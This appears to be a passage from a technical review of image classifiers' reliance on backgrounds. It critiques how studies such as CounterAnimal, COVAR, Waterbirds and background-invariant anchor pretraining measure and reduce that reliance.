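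w_k = (s − s_k) / Σ (s − s_j)

where the sum runs over all the clusters. The weights make up a heat map. A segmentation program, GroundedSAM, outlines the foreground, and the heat map's overlap with the areas inside and outside the outline decides whether the error counts as foreground-driven or background-driven. For foreground errors, the language model GPT-4o judges whether the predicted and correct classes look alike, as chimpanzees and siamangs do.

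Some evidence supports the individual steps. When the researchers replaced the highest-ranked pixels with noise, CLIP's accuracy fell faster than with the other heat maps they tried. GroundedSAM's outlines also closely matched existing outlines of ImageNet objects. But neither check shows that the method assigns errors to the right cause.

The method could easily miss backgrounds that change the outcome of a close decision. Suppose a jaguar's appearance adds 10 points to the score for "jaguar" and 9.8 to the score for "cheetah", and the grass behind it adds 0.5 to "cheetah". CLIP then predicts "cheetah". About 95% of that score comes from the animal, so the method would probably classify this as a foreground error, but CLIP would have been right without the grass. Most errors on CounterAnimal are confusions between similar classes, where a small contribution from the background matters most.

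The overlap measure, intersection over union, can also be biased towards the foreground. It divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover. Suppose the animal fills 20% of the picture and the hottest part of the heat map covers 10%, with 70% of that hot area on the background. The hot area's overlap is then 3/27 (0.11) with the animal and 7/83 (0.08) with the background. If the region with the larger overlap determines the type of error, this counts as a foreground error.

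The outlines add to this bias because Agarwal and colleagues asked GroundedSAM to include all "foreground objects". An error caused by a bucket next to the animal therefore counts as a foreground error, although the bucket is as irrelevant to the label as the scenery. The true share of background errors could be well above 7%. Researchers could measure how much the method misses by testing it on a network trained on images whose backgrounds were deliberately matched to the labels, as Adebayo and colleagues did for other heat maps.

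### Removing the background from the photographs

Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) raise a separate objection to CounterAnimal in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* Object-centric learning tries to represent each object in a picture separately from its surroundings. The researchers used a segmentation network to outline the animals, replaced everything else with grey, then cropped and enlarged what was left. If the backgrounds caused the whole gap between the common and uncommon sets, removing them should have closed it.

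For one version of CLIP, the gap fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. For AlphaCLIP, a variant that takes the outline as an extra input but still receives the background, it fell only from 17.0 to 15.2. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that the uncommon photographs may simply be harder, by about 8 to 10 points.

The AlphaCLIP result is weaker evidence because the background can still affect the answer. On Waterbirds, AlphaCLIP reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% with the outlines, while CLIP reached 96.0% with grey backgrounds. The grey-background test also enlarges the animals, which removes differences in size as well as scenery, so the 6.5-point reduction may overstate the background's effect. But the segmentation network may cut out animals less accurately in unusual settings, which would leave a gap for reasons unrelated to CLIP.

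Another concern is that the researchers chose, from the possible outlines, the one that made CLIP most confident in the correct label. This seems to matter little here, since choosing without the label still left a gap of 8.8 points.

Removing the background closed 43% of the gap, whereas the heat maps linked only about a tenth of it to background errors. The two studies used different versions of CLIP, and their methods measure different things. Masking detects any background that changes the model's answer, including one that tips a close decision between a jaguar and a cheetah. Masking is therefore the better measure of how much backgrounds matter, despite the side effects of cropping. But for two other versions of CLIP, removing the background left the gaps at about 10 and 6 points, so backgrounds probably explain little of them.

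### COVAR and the missing placebo

Agarwal and colleagues built their own dataset, COVAR, to change one property of a picture at a time. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor, Emu2, to place every object in 20 settings, such as a snowy landscape and a living room, for a total of 33,000 pictures. With all 1,000 ImageNet classes as possible answers, CLIP's accuracy was on average 23.78 points lower on these pictures than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but it fell by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

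This drop combines the effect of a new background with any damage from the editing. The researchers instructed Emu2 to keep the object intact, but it may have altered the object anyway, as the instruction-based editor in Alavi's pilot usually did. COVAR has no placebo edit, such as moving a slug from one bed of leaves to another, to separate these effects. CLIP's accuracy on slugs may have fallen so much because it recognises them by their surroundings, or because the editor spoiled their fine detail.

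The existing pictures could provide a partial control. Every object appears in all 20 settings, some of which suit it, such as a savanna for a zebra. Comparing zebras on the savanna with zebras in a living room would use edited pictures on both sides, much as ImageNet-9 does when it compares Mixed-Same with Mixed-Rand.

The heat maps do not account for the drop either. CLIP classified 52.2% of the pictures with new backgrounds correctly, and the heat maps linked 15.6% of its errors to the background. Those errors make up about 7.5% of all the pictures, which is less than a third of the 23.78-point drop. COVAR is a poor test of backgrounds if damaged objects caused most of the rest, but the case against CounterAnimal is weaker if the heat maps missed many background errors.

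CLIP's wrong predictions are more informative. For pictures with railway tracks, it often predicted "locomotive" or "bullet train" even when the object was unrelated to trains. Damage to the object alone would not favour these labels, so the tracks probably influenced CLIP, unless the editor sometimes added a train.

COVAR also shows why photographs with different backgrounds are hard to compare. When the researchers made the objects smaller by extending the scene around them, CLIP's accuracy fell to 25.0%, and the share of errors traced to the background rose to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint lowered accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but left the background's share of errors nearly unchanged at 16.8%. If people photograph animals from further away in uncommon settings, the smaller animals could account for part of CounterAnimal's gap.

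### Zero-shot models on Waterbirds

Waterbirds controls the size and pose of the birds, but a low score on it can still have causes other than the background. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* tested three models on Waterbirds without training them on the task. CLIP compared each picture with the names of the two classes. SAM3, a segmentation model, marked the areas that matched each name, and the name with the larger area was the answer. Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, was told to ignore the background and say whether the picture showed a landbird or a waterbird species.

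The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows the range of worst-group accuracies over the six splits of Spawrious, the dog-breed dataset.

| Model | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Spawrious, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.0 | 31.5 | 79.6–92.4 |
| SAM3 | 64.1 | 38.0 | 51.2–64.0 |
| Qwen3-VL | 86.5 | 70.6 | 72.8–85.7 |

Qwen3-VL scored significantly lower on Waterbirds without the instruction to ignore the background. The instruction contains no information about birds, so the drop suggests that the background misled the model.

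Much of CLIP's difficulty probably comes from the categories. "Landbird" is an uncommon word in captions, and pictures captioned "waterbird" usually show water. Rubinstein and colleagues instead had CLIP choose among species names, then converted its answer to landbird or waterbird. Its worst-group accuracy was 83.6% with the original backgrounds, 52 points higher than in the table. Their version of CLIP was smaller than the one that scored 31.5%, so a lack of capacity probably doesn't explain the low score.

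The background still matters when the prompts name species. With the true outlines and a grey background, the same model reached 96.7%, although this also enlarged the birds. A classifier that treats the mislabelled meadowlarks, pewees and towhees as landbirds could reach at most about 93%, so the conversion from species to type probably repeats the benchmark's mistakes. A model that has to choose directly between "landbird" and "waterbird" doesn't have this advantage, and is marked wrong whenever it correctly calls one of these species a landbird.

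Difficult categories can also make a model rely more on the background. If a gull only weakly matches the word "waterbird", a forest background can easily outweigh that match, but it may not outweigh a strong match with "herring gull". CLIP's much higher scores on Spawrious fit this explanation, since dog breed names are common in captions. The AutoBackSwap researchers suggest that weaker links between those breeds and particular scenes also helped.

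Accuracies for all four Waterbirds groups would help to separate the explanations. CLIP relies on the scenery if it fails mainly on birds with mismatched backgrounds, but has trouble with the waterbird category if it fails on waterbirds against any background.

### Training on composites and testing on photographs

Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested directly whether robustness learned from composites carries over to photographs. Their method, background-invariant anchor pretraining (BAP), assumes that a model represents a scene roughly as the sum of its parts:

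z ≈ v_object + v_background

Here z is the list of features the model computes for the whole picture. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between the direction of z and that of the sum averaged 0.82 for CLIP and 0.91 for SigLIP 2, a model like CLIP, but only 0.66 for DINOv2, which learns from images without captions.

If the assumption holds, averaging the features of one bird over many random backgrounds leaves the bird's features plus an average background, which is the same for every bird and so can't help tell them apart. BAP pastes each of about 5,000 CUB birds onto 10 random scenes and stores the averaged features as that bird's "anchor". It then retrains the model until the bird's features point towards its anchor on any background. Researchers can then use the model zero-shot or train a simple classifier on its features.

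On Waterbirds without minority groups, a classifier trained on CLIP's original features had a worst-group accuracy of 24.5%, which rose to 91.8% after BAP. A control model trained on the same composites with ordinary class labels reached 71.4%, so training on birds with random backgrounds explains much but not all of the improvement. This test favours BAP because BAP's training pictures combine CUB birds with Places scenes, as Waterbirds does, although Zaazou and Thomas excluded birds that appear in the validation and test sets from those pictures.

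A harder test then used two pairs of similar birds from CounterAnimal: bramblings and bulbuls, and ptarmigans and prairie chickens. The classifier trained on photographs that showed each species against only one type of background, and the test included photographs of each species against the other's background. BAP raised worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points for both pairs and beat the control.

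A similar experiment used photographs of vehicles from NICO++. The pretraining composites contained cars and other vehicles but no trucks. The classifier then learned from photographs of cars on grass and trucks on water. Worst-group accuracy was 30 points higher than with CLIP's original features, so the benefit extended to a kind of vehicle missing from the composites.

The next table gives zero-shot results, which don't depend on a classifier trained with misleading backgrounds. The figures are worst-group accuracies in per cent.

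| Task | Pictures | Model | Before BAP | After BAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Composites | SigLIP 2 | 50.9 | 59.1 |
| Bramblings and bulbuls | Photographs | SigLIP 2 | 36.3 | 56.7 |
| Waterbirds | Composites | CLIP | 47.2 | 71.6 |
| Cars and trucks | Photographs | CLIP | 56.5 | 63.1 |

SigLIP 2 improved more on the photographs, while CLIP improved more on the composites. The tasks differ too much to show whether BAP helps more on photographs or composites, but the gains don't disappear on photographs. Differences in difficulty between photographs can't explain these gains, because each model was tested on the same pictures before and after BAP.

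The evidence is still limited, because this experiment used only two pairs of birds and CounterAnimal has 45 kinds of animal. For bramblings and bulbuls, SigLIP 2's 56.7% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. BAP also makes a model worse at recognising scenes, which could reduce accuracy where the background is a useful clue.

Another of Zaazou and Thomas's experiments shows that testing only on composites can hide a model's failure on natural photographs. They replaced the anchors with two random directions, one for each class, and trained the model to map every composite to the direction for its class. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on composites but fell to as low as 11.7% on natural photographs. The model had learned to ignore the backgrounds in the composites but had lost much of what it knew about the objects.

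### When the gap isn't a background problem

A confound may explain little of even a large accuracy gap between groups of real photographs. In Dollar Street, the set of household photographs, classifiers recognise objects better in some places than in others. Bell and colleagues found that K was low for this dataset, meaning that reweighting helped the worst group little more than ordinary training did. A link between type of object and place is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

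The objects themselves may be harder to recognise. Stoves can look very different from one home to another, and a model may have been trained on few examples of some designs. However, K covers only the confound recorded in the group labels. If poor lighting or cluttered rooms cause errors, reweighting by place might not correct them, and K could be low despite a confound. If the labels do capture the relevant differences, more photographs of those rarer designs would probably help more than a method for ignoring the background.
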